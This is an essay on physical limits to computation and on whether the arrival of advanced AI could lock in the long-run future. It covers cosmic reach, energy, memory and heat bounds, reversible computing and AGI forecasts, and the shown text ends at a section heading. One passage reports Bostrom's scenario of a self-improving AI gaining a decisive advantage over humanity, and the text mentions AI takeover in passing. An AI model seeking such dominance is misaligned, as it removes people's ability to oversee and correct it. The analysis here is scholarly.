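# Physical Limits on Computation and Whether Present Decisions About AI Set the Long-Run Future

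## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Physical limits on computation are the most information a piece of matter can hold, and the most steps of calculation it can perform, under the laws of nature. They apply to every possible computer, including brains and machines that nobody has designed yet. The expansion of the universe adds another limit, because it leaves only part of the universe within reach of travellers from Earth. Any civilisation that starts here can therefore do only a finite amount of computing, however long it lasts.

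Some philosophers and AI researchers think the physical limits on computation bear on decisions today. They argue that growth and invention must eventually end, and that advanced AI might then be able to keep goals and property ownership fixed. If so, the goals and rules that people set around the arrival of advanced AI could govern what happens to most of the matter and energy that anyone from Earth will ever use. Whether physics makes the present decisive in this way, by capping all future computing, matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-run future are a leading consideration in choosing what to do now.

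The argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Physics caps the total computing and the total resources that a civilisation from Earth can ever have.
2. Near that cap, growth and invention slow down, so the old causes of upheaval fade.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human can, makes it possible to hold goals and property in place for very long periods.
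4. The means of doing this may arrive within decades.
5. So the choices people make around that time shape the use of most reachable resources.

The verb in premise 5 is "shape", which is weaker than "determine". The philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent longtermist, gives a rough estimate of how much weaker in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Even a leading supporter of the argument, then, expects about two thirds of the variance to remain at the end of the century.

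### Where the idea comes from

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present "the hinge of history" and added that, if people act wisely, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), MacAskill writes that Parfit asserted this claim in his books without arguing for it. MacAskill concludes that the claim, as he interprets it, is probably false.

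Parfit was thinking mainly of survival. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, applied the idea to goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that the first AI to far exceed human intelligence might well gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that "its goals would then determine how humanity's cosmic endowment will be used". In his scenario, one AI improves itself so quickly, perhaps over days or weeks, that it outclasses all of humanity combined. The five-premise argument does not require anything this extreme. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the fullest case for premise 3. It assumes only AI of roughly human ability and a dominant group of governments or other powers willing to use it to build a lasting institution.

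### The basic terms

Reachable resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to and use. Bostrom calls them the "cosmic endowment". They shrink over time because the expansion of space is speeding up, which carries galaxies out of reach even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so we can still influence less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe, and about three more become unreachable each year.

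Cosmologists call this boundary the cosmic event horizon. The encyclopedia article *The Expanding Universe* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image from the Hubble Space Telescope, have already crossed this horizon.

Bostrom estimates that the cosmic endowment is at least about 10^85 operations, where an operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit. The expression 10^85 means a 1 followed by 85 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^85 is a thousand times 10^82. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, gives the equivalent of 10^85 operations as 10^58 human lives run as software. Dividing powers of ten means subtracting their exponents, so the estimate allows 10^27 operations per life. An error of a factor of a thousand would change the total only to 10^82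 or 10^88, which is why writers on this subject can tolerate uncertainties that would make most other calculations useless.

Technological maturity is the hypothetical state in which nearly all useful technology has been discovered. Kitchen spoons are more or less there already, since nobody expects a new design to disrupt an industry or a government. At technological maturity, the same would be true of weapons, medicines and computers.

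Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "AGI" to mean an AI system that equals or beats any given person at every task, on both quality and cost. An employer with access to such a system would never get better or cheaper work by hiring a person instead, whether to audit accounts or to settle a pay dispute. They set the bar at human level because they think they understand human-level intelligence better than anything above it, and because superintelligence does not seem important to their argument.

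An outcome is path dependent if it lasts and would have been different had earlier events gone another way. One example is the side of the road on which a country drives. Either side works, but early custom determined which one was used, and every new car and junction makes switching more expensive. Sweden still switched in 1967. Early choices in AI may have similarly lasting effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) predicts that decisions about architectures, datasets and whether to release models openly will carry over into the properties of later systems.

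Effects that fade after a few decades would not support premise 5, however. The argument needs effects that meet a stricter standard, which MacAskill calls persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes the expected value of the distant future. Driving on the left meets the first condition but presumably not the other two.

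### Why lock-in means a fall in uncertainty

In everyday use, "lock-in" suggests a situation that cannot be changed. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the word in roughly this sense, for a stricter form of path dependence in which a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses it similarly, for cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

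Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject that approach because anyone who says change is impossible has to say for whom, and which options that person or system has. Suppose a government builds an AI to enforce a constitution and designs it to want the constitution left alone. The AI may have the intelligence and the legal authority to amend the text, but it will never do so. Whether that makes amendment "impossible" depends on what one means by an ability. Philosophers have long disagreed about that, and settling it would do little to help predict anything.

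Their own definition is based on what an informed observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. For example, a woman who has been a vegetarian for forty years could order a steak tonight, but nobody who knows her expects her to. When she was fifteen, her adult diet was hard to predict, but by the time she was thirty, say, people who knew her could predict it. On this definition, her diet became locked in somewhere between those ages, though she never lost the ability to eat meat.

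MacAskill adopts the same definition, for a related reason. Some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change how they shape society but never do. The definition also covers societies that keep changing after the decisive event. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country had become dominant could still matter very much.

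One problem with defining lock-in by uncertainty is that uncertainty can fall just because somebody has learned something. A historian who reads a new archive may become less uncertain without locking anything in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore count only changes in the probabilities assigned by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but who still treats things like the weather as random.

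The definition's proponents admit that it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same category as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The definition is also imprecise, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". It is broad enough to include human extinction, as well as the departure of many independent groups of settlers in different directions through space, if that makes global coordination permanently infeasible. Most of the debate concerns a narrower kind, global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much reduced set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it.

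### What each premise rests on

The evidence for premise 1 comes from physics. It is the best supported of the five premises, but it is not certain. Ord's distances assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He warns that the analysis would need to be redone if a model without continued acceleration replaced it.

Premise 2 combines physics with economics. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue the physical part. Nothing travels faster than light, so the amount of matter a civilisation can collect grows at most with the cube of time, and growth at any steady percentage rate eventually exceeds cubic growth. The claim about invention is weaker. Matter can take only finitely many arrangements, so the number of possible inventions is finite, but the number of arrangements is so large that we can't infer from this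 alone when useful new inventions will run out.

Premise 2 also removes only one of the main causes of political upheaval. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the main reasons why governments have fallen or changed in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and generations, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Only new technology depends directly on invention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and countries can fight wars with old weapons. Premise 3 therefore has to rule out the other three causes.

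Premise 3 is a matter for computer science and politics. It depends on whether engineers could build AI systems that keep to a set of goals and check one another for drift, and whether anyone could protect such an arrangement from rivals. Writing is a modest precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that religious practices and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. A text still needs people to interpret and enforce it, whereas AGI might do both itself.

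The only evidence for premise 4 is forecasts, and they disagree by decades. Most experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. (The survey's test for AGI was whether more than half of its own panel would agree that it exists.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down. The experts' later dates deserve some suspicion, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both AI experts and forecasters with strong track records had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. But AI with the stabilising features needed for lock-in could take longer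 to develop than AGI, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. "Within decades" still seems a fair reading of the forecasts, and premise 4 claims only that such AI may arrive in that time.

Premise 5 draws on politics and philosophy and does not follow from the other four premises as they stand. Even if people could hold goals in place, as premise 3 states, their choices will shape the use of most resources only if somebody uses the means to do this or stability comes about by default. MacAskill thinks somebody will, because rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves and their creeds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. That seems right to me, but it might take ten thousand years, and premise 5 requires it to happen around the arrival of AGI.

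Early choices might also be irrelevant to the long-run future. Humanity could be almost certain to die out within a million years. Competition could push all life in space towards reproducing as much as possible, or moral reflection could lead everyone to the same goal. In each of these cases the outcome is more or less settled already, and no decision about AI will change it. Alternatively, the choices of intelligent beings might stay unpredictable for ever, in which case no decision would settle the long-run future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider permanent unpredictability unlikely, but grant that one could reasonably argue that any of the other three possibilities is probable.

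### Why the physical cap is not enough

Sandberg and Manheim consider almost exactly the case in which premise 1 is true and the other premises are set aside. Exponential growth must eventually give way to slower growth, and one could call that turning point a hinge of history. But its date depends on when the limits begin to bind, which may be very far off. A change in the growth rate also does not make any decision irreversible. After growth slows, a civilisation could still hold what longtermists call a long reflection, an extended period of deliberation about what to do with the future, and change course drastically as a result. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that the claim that decisions at the hinge are irreversible needs a separate argument.

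Premise 1 contributes scarcity to the argument. If resources could grow without limit, later generations could always build something far larger than whatever their ancestors had claimed. With a finite stock, energy that one group uses is gone for everyone else. But we can know the total without knowing who will decide how to use it, or whether they can later change their minds.

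## How much a given amount of matter and energy can compute

The case for Premise 1 starts with single machines, because estimating how much a galaxy could compute requires knowing how much a kilogram of matter or a joule of energy can compute. Physics sets separate limits on a computer's speed, its memory and the heat it gives off. Present machines are far from all three limits, but engineers will reach the one on heat long before the other two.

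### Speed: the Margolus–Levitin bound

To compute, a computer must change from one state to a distinguishable one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Margolus and Levitin derived the minimum time for such a change in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). Their result means that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

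This is because a changing quantum system is a combination of components with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its earlier state once the components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. If the average energy is low, they drift apart slowly. Only energy above the system's lowest possible energy counts, because the drift depends on differences in energy.

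To prove the bound, let p_n be the probability that the system has energy E_n, measured from the lowest. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is the sum of p_n × e^(−iE_n t/ħ), and the two states are fully distinguishable when this sum is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), so the real part of the overlap is at least 1 − 2Et/(πħ) plus a multiple of the imaginary part. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so t must be at least πħ/(2E).

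The formula gives about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. That rate applies to a system alternating between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system running through a long sequence of different states can reach only half that rate, about 3 × 10^33. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one slows down in proportion. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (Cao, Chen and Li, 2008) extended the bound to moving systems, so that observers travelling at different speeds agree on the greatest number of operations a machine could have performed.

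The theorem limits how fast a system can pass through distinguishable states, and many writers assume that every operation needs a new one. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that this assumption is false. In Jordan's design, a quantum computer's progress through its program behaves like a wave moving along a line, with one position for each step. The wave is about as long as the whole program, so moving it one step barely changes it. The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states however long the program is, and the ratio of speed to energy can grow without limit.

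Jordan doubts that this makes unlimited computing possible in our universe. If the forces between its parts have a fixed strength, the machine needs less energy for longer programs but runs no faster, and Jordan leaves open whether it could tolerate noise. Computing speed is also limited if bits must be some minimum distance apart, because signals between them cannot travel faster than light. Still, a limit on energy caps the number of operations only if there is also a limit on how much information fits into a given space.

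### Memory: the Bekenstein bound

Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed the bound to protect the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in, and therefore how much information it could store. If someone dropped a box with a great deal of entropy but hardly any energy into a black hole, the box's entropy would be gone, while the hole's own entropy, which depends on its surface area, would barely rise. Total entropy would then fall, so Bekenstein conjectured that no such box can exist.

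Physicists took decades to turn this into a theorem, mostly because "radius", "energy" and "entropy" are hard to define for a quantum system. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page 2018) lists many counterexamples. For instance, quantum fields between conducting plates can have negative energy, for which the formula would require negative entropy. Bekenstein usually replied by counting the energy of the whole system, including the plates. But a whole system has no sharp edge, since even the electron in a hydrogen atom has a small chance of being arbitrarily far from the nucleus.

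Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008). A region has some entropy even when it is empty, so Casini counted only the entropy above that amount. He also replaced the product of radius and energy with a single, precisely defined quantity. The inequality then follows because relative entropy, a measure of how well someone could distinguish the region from empty space, is never negative. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2024) explains that Casini's version holds for every quantum state and means much the same as Bekenstein's wherever an object has a clear size and energy. Casini's version also resolves a well-known objection, that a universe with enough kinds of particle could hold extra entropy without extra energy. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives a version for a field that interacts with itself.

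Proving the Bekenstein bound for entropy doesn't quite prove that it limits information storage. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) call the general reading of the bound as a limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". They tested it on a model in which a sender with access to all of space signals to a receiver confined to part of it. Ordinary bits and their quantum equivalents obeyed the bound, but "zero-bits", a weaker resource useful for tasks such as checking a quantum state's identity, did not. The exception vanished when Hayden and Wang also restricted the sender's space and energy. A self-contained computer seems unlikely to benefit from the exception, since it writes and reads its memory inside the same region.

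### Heat: the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the least energy a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a one-watt device could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits each second.

The limit exists because the laws of physics, at the smallest scale, never turn two different states into the same state. If a bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or as 1, the information about its starting value must remain somewhere else. In practice it passes into the motion of nearby molecules, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by k ln 2 and so releases kT ln 2 of heat. The argument assumes that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The heat released is proportional to the temperature,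 T.

The Margolus–Levitin bound allows a machine with one joule of energy to perform about 3 × 10^33 operations per second without using that energy up. Erasing bits does use energy, and dissipating one joule as heat at room temperature allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. For any machine that erases a bit at nearly every step, as present computers do, heat is therefore a much tighter constraint than speed.

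### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calculated what one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute at most. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much as 21 megatons of TNT releases. Multiplying by 2/(πħ) gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. (The slower rate for long sequences would halve this, which hardly matters at such a scale.)

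The Bekenstein bound would allow a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere to store about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd used a much lower figure, because only black holes are known to reach the bound. He calculated the entropy the kilogram would have if all its energy took the form of light filling the litre, and got 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This is a slight underestimate because it leaves out other low-mass particles, but even ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise the total only tenfold.

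Those 10^31 bits can also be used to check the speed. Spread evenly through a litre, they would be about 4 × 10^-12 metres apart, a distance light crosses in 10^-20 seconds. If each bit could change no more often than a signal could arrive from its neighbour, the machine would perform at most about 2 × 10^51 operations per second. This estimate is within a factor of four of Lloyd's figure and doesn't use the assumption that Jordan refuted, but it assumes that light filling the litre sets the density of the bits.

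The machine would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, roughly forty times that of the Sun's core. Nearly all of an ordinary laptop's energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. To run at the limit, a machine would have to release all of that energy while keeping it inside the litre. Its memory would then be a ball of radiation, which Lloyd compares to "a thermonuclear explosion".

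Nobody knows how to control such a machine, and Lloyd doesn't suggest that anyone will. Even with perfect control, the machine would have to expel its errors through its surface as heat, and Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. At that rate, it would still take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. So 5 × 10^50 is a ceiling that follows from very general laws, and real machines will probably stay far below it.

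Lloyd's figures for other kinds of one-kilogram computer suggest how far:

| One kilogram of matter as | Bits | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop of about 2000 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 |
| Radiation in one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 |
| A black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 |

The black hole would be much smaller than a proton, would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and could compute only if physicists' best guesses about quantum gravity are right. Ordinary matter is the more useful comparison, and its limit comes from chemistry. Anders Sandberg notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that above about 10^15 changes per second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of molecular bonds and the computer starts to break up. Multiplying Lloyd's radiation figure by the mass of a galaxy therefore gives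 ten orders of magnitude more computation than solid matter could deliver.

### Computing without erasing

Computers of the present kind could not reach even the figure for ordinary matter. If 10^40 operations per second each erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine near this limit would have to avoid erasing bits.

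In principle, a logical operation can avoid giving off heat if it loses no information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed this, correcting a 1949 suggestion by John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first electronic computers, that every logical operation must give off about kT of heat. AND loses information because it takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. NOT loses none, because applying it again restores the input.

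Reversible computing replaces operations like AND with ones that keep enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves two unchanged, and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores the original state. Circuits built from gates like this can run any program.

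Saving every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett described a solution: run the program forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, then run the program in reverse to return the working space to its starting state. This takes extra steps and memory but doesn't require erasing the intermediate results. The energy that drives each gate can go back to the power supply afterwards. The Margolus–Levitin bound still applies, so a reversible computer needs energy to run at a given speed, but it need not turn that energy into heat.

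Errors bring some of the heat back, because a bit that flips by accident adds entropy to the machine, and removing that entropy takes energy at the Landauer rate. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, show that with an error probability of ε per operation, the entropy to remove is about ε log(1/ε) per operation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the computation. If the kilogram of ordinary matter made only one error in 10^15 operations, it would still have to shed about 1.4 megawatts of heat at room temperature, about one 20-trillionth of what it would give off by erasing a bit in every operation. Because removing this entropy keeps using energy, a machine with a finite supply cannot compute for ever.

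Faster computation also wastes more energy per operation. A conventional chip charges its circuits abruptly, which wastes half of the energy drawn from the supply. Raising the voltage gradually wastes much less, and doubling the charging time roughly halves the loss. A reversible circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed therefore wastes about a tenth as much energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many circuits. This makes little economic sense when chips are expensive and electricity is cheap, but it would suit a civilisation with plenty of time and a fixed stock of energy much better.

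Engineers have only started to build such hardware. Vaire, a British start-up, is developing reversible chips for AI and other uses. According to Kahn (2025), the company believed from early tests of components that its approach could halve the electricity many computations need, but nobody had independently verified this. In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

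The result is encouraging, but the chip is a long way from a competitive processor. Vaire told eeNews Europe that it had put most of its effort into the part that recycles energy and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would concentrate on logic. The first chip also used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind those used for leading chips. The 30% saving shows that a working chip can recover some of the energy it would otherwise lose, but it doesn't test whether a machine can get below the Landauer limit, because conventional circuits waste thousands of times more energy than that.

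### How far present chips are from the limits

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a single operation by a 5-nanometre transistor releases about 10^-16 joules of heat. This is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Recent AI chips use transistors of roughly this generation or a little newer. The gap is much wider for whole calculations, because multiplying two numbers requires switching many transistors. A multiplication that switched a thousand of them would use 10^-13 joules, or 35 million times the limit for erasing one bit, not including the energy needed to fetch the numbers from memory.

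Energy efficiency is improving slowly relative to this gap. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor and could reach the market within about five years. If efficiency kept improving 1.7-fold every five years, transistors would take about a century to go from 10^-16 joules to the Landauer limit.

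Conventional transistors will probably stop well short of the Landauer limit. Heat causes random motion in a chip, so a bit held in place by an energy barrier close to the limit would have about an even chance of flipping by accident. Reducing that chance to one in 10^15 requires a barrier about fifty times higher. Present designs go well beyond this and use a great many electrons for each bit, because this makes chips reliable and easier to manufacture.

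Cooling a chip lowers the limit but doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because refrigeration also takes energy. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the least energy physics allows. It works at −269°C, about 4 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is some seventy times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about seventy joules of work to move each joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature, which cancels the gain exactly. Real refrigerators need far more. The device is still impressive, since five times the limit is far better than 35,000 times, but Amir notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

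Moving data is the other early obstacle. Signals already travel at close to the speed of light, so they can get little faster, and light covers only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The faster a processor runs, the smaller it has to be for its parts to stay synchronised. Large memories also take a long time to read. Lloyd calculates that a computer with 10^23 bits of memory, transferring 10^12 bits per second, would need thousands of years to read its whole memory once.

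Sandberg is more optimistic about cost. He fitted past improvements in operations per second per dollar with curves that eventually level off, and the median curve implied a further improvement of about 20 orders of magnitude. I doubt conventional chips can improve that much. Once hardware becomes cheap, electricity makes up most of the price of an operation, and energy use per operation can fall only another four or five orders of magnitude before it reaches the Landauer limit. Gains that large would need reversible computing or far cheaper energy.

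### Why a cap on operations is not a cap on results

The number of operations needed to get an answer depends on the method. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. For N data points, the direct method takes about N² steps and the fast one about N log N. For a million points, the fast method cuts the work about 50,000-fold, which is more than the gap between a 5-nanometre transistor and the Landauer limit. Sandberg also notes that better algorithms have often contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, and that future ones are very hard to predict.

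Two discoveries from 2026 illustrate how much can change. One concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether any setting of n switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. At one operation per attempt, the 10^85 operations that Bostrom estimates for the entire cosmic endowment would be enough for at most 282 switches.

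Cleverer methods already existed, but most computer scientists believed that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this belief, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If an algorithm took 2^√n steps, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same 10^85 operations would be enough for almost 80,000 switches. The physical limit on computing would be unchanged, but a civilisation could do far more within it. Fortnow also explains that many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis, so they no longer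 show that those problems are hard.

The second discovery concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third and makes up most of the work in training and running AI models. The school method takes about n³ arithmetic operations for grids with n rows. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The exponent has a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and outside researchers have re-proved the faster method. With a million rows, going from n³ to n^(9/4) would cut the work about 30,000-fold if constant factors are ignored, but those factors can be large enough to make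 such methods useless in practice.

The proof also rules out any smaller exponent. With 10^85 operations, a computer can therefore multiply grids with at most about 10^38 rows, ignoring constant factors, and no future invention will raise that limit much. For most problems, including 3-SAT, nobody has proved a limit nearly as precise.

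## How much computation the reachable universe allows

A limit on computation per kilogram or per joule limits a civilisation's total computation only if its supply of matter and energy is finite. The universe may well last for ever, but the expansion of space is accelerating, so a civilisation could not reach every galaxy however long it travelled.

### Why endless time does not give endless reach

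A grid drawn through space, with lines one light year apart today, would stretch as space expands, and distant galaxies would keep roughly the same places on it. Light leaving Earth now crosses one square a year, but once distances have doubled it will cross only half a square a year. Ord calculates that in the long run the distances between far-apart galaxies will double every 12 billion years, so light will cross half as many squares in each such period as in the one before. The total number of squares it can ever cross is therefore finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

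Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to today. The total distance light can cover from now on, measured on a grid that expands with space, is the integral of c/a(t) over all future time. If space grows exponentially at a rate H, then a(t) = e^(Ht) and the integral is c/H, or about 17.3 billion light years. The actual distance is 16.5 billion light years, because space is currently expanding a little faster than its long-run rate. Without acceleration, the integral would grow without limit and light could eventually reach any galaxy.

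About 20 billion galaxies lie within the horizon, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Light could reach all of them, but a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cover only a tenth of the distance, and so reach a thousandth of the volume, or some 20 million galaxies. A spacecraft slower than about 0.2% of light speed could not escape the Milky Way. Travellers at nearly the speed of light would reach half of the 20 billion galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion years, when many small stars will still be burning.

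The three galaxies lost each year are about one part in five billion of the total, so the losses add up slowly. A civilisation that waited a million years before setting out would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and one that waited 100 million years would lose about 2%. The loss reaches a fifth after a billion years and four fifths after ten billion.

After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will remain within reach. It consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, which gravity holds together despite the expansion of the universe. Other groups will become isolated at about the same time, and from then on nothing that happens in one can affect another.

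The energy that the reachable galaxies could supply depends heavily on technology. A civilisation that only collected starlight would miss almost all of it, because stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either.

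### Krauss and Starkman's cap

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman used the horizon to calculate how much information a civilisation could ever process in one place. They assumed almost perfect technology, so their answer is an upper limit.

In their scenario, self-copying machines leave home in every direction at nearly the speed of light. Wherever they find matter, they build factories that turn its entire mass into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once. The factories then beam the radiation home. Sending the matter itself would waste more. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation that burned some of the matter to push the rest home would keep only 7.7% of what it could reach.

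A machine that goes more than halfway to the horizon can never send anything back, because the outward trip uses more than half the distance that light can ever cover. The region within the halfway point holds an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. Energy sent back from there as radiation is partly lost, because the expansion of space stretches its wavelength. If a machine is a fraction x of the way to the horizon, the share of its energy that arrives is (1 − 2x)/(1 − x). That is two thirds for a machine a quarter of the way out, and almost nothing for one near the halfway point. Krauss and Starkman put the average share at one eighth. Multiplying the two eighths gives 1/64, so about 3.5 × 10^67 joules of the energy in the matter now inside the horizon returns.

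The second factor of one-eighth appears to be too low. Krauss and Starkman's integral reduces the density of matter as space expands but keeps each region at its present volume, so it leaves out some of the matter. If the mass of each region stays constant, the average share that arrives is about 36%, and the combined share rises from 1/64 to about 1/22. Krauss and Starkman also note that their assumption of purely exponential expansion makes the energy too low by a factor of about two. Neither correction matters much because the final total is on the order of 10^120.

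The next step is to find the lowest temperature at which the computer could run. In a universe with accelerating expansion, space never becomes perfectly cold, because the horizon gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does. Its temperature is ħH/(2πk), which is about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer could get colder than this only by spending energy on refrigeration. The Landauer limit at this temperature is:

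1.38 × 10^-23 × 2.7 × 10^-30 × 0.693 ≈ 2.6 × 10^-53 joules per bit

Dividing the energy by the cost of each bit gives the cap:

3.5 × 10^67 ÷ 2.6 × 10^-53 ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits

The cap applies to erased bits. A reversible computer that makes one error in 10^15 operations has to erase only about one bit for every 20 trillion operations, so its cap on operations would be closer to 10^133.

Beaming energy home wastes much of it, so Krauss and Starkman also considered placing computers where the energy is and sending home only the results. Each computer must send its results before a deadline, or they will never arrive. The time available is ln((1 − x)/x)/H, where x is the computer's distance as a fraction of the distance to the horizon and H is the expansion rate of the universe. This is about 15 billion years for a computer a quarter of the way to the horizon and zero for one halfway there.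 Krauss and Starkman multiplied each computer's time by the maximum speed the Margolus–Levitin bound allows for its energy. The total was about a sixth of what a central computer could process, because the central computer has unlimited time to use its energy.

This comparison matters only if the results must be brought together in one place. A civilisation that wanted as many happy lives as possible, for example, could run them separately in each galaxy. Ord concludes that a civilisation would maximise total computation by spreading out as far as possible and computing separately in each cluster.

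### Comparing the cap with the past

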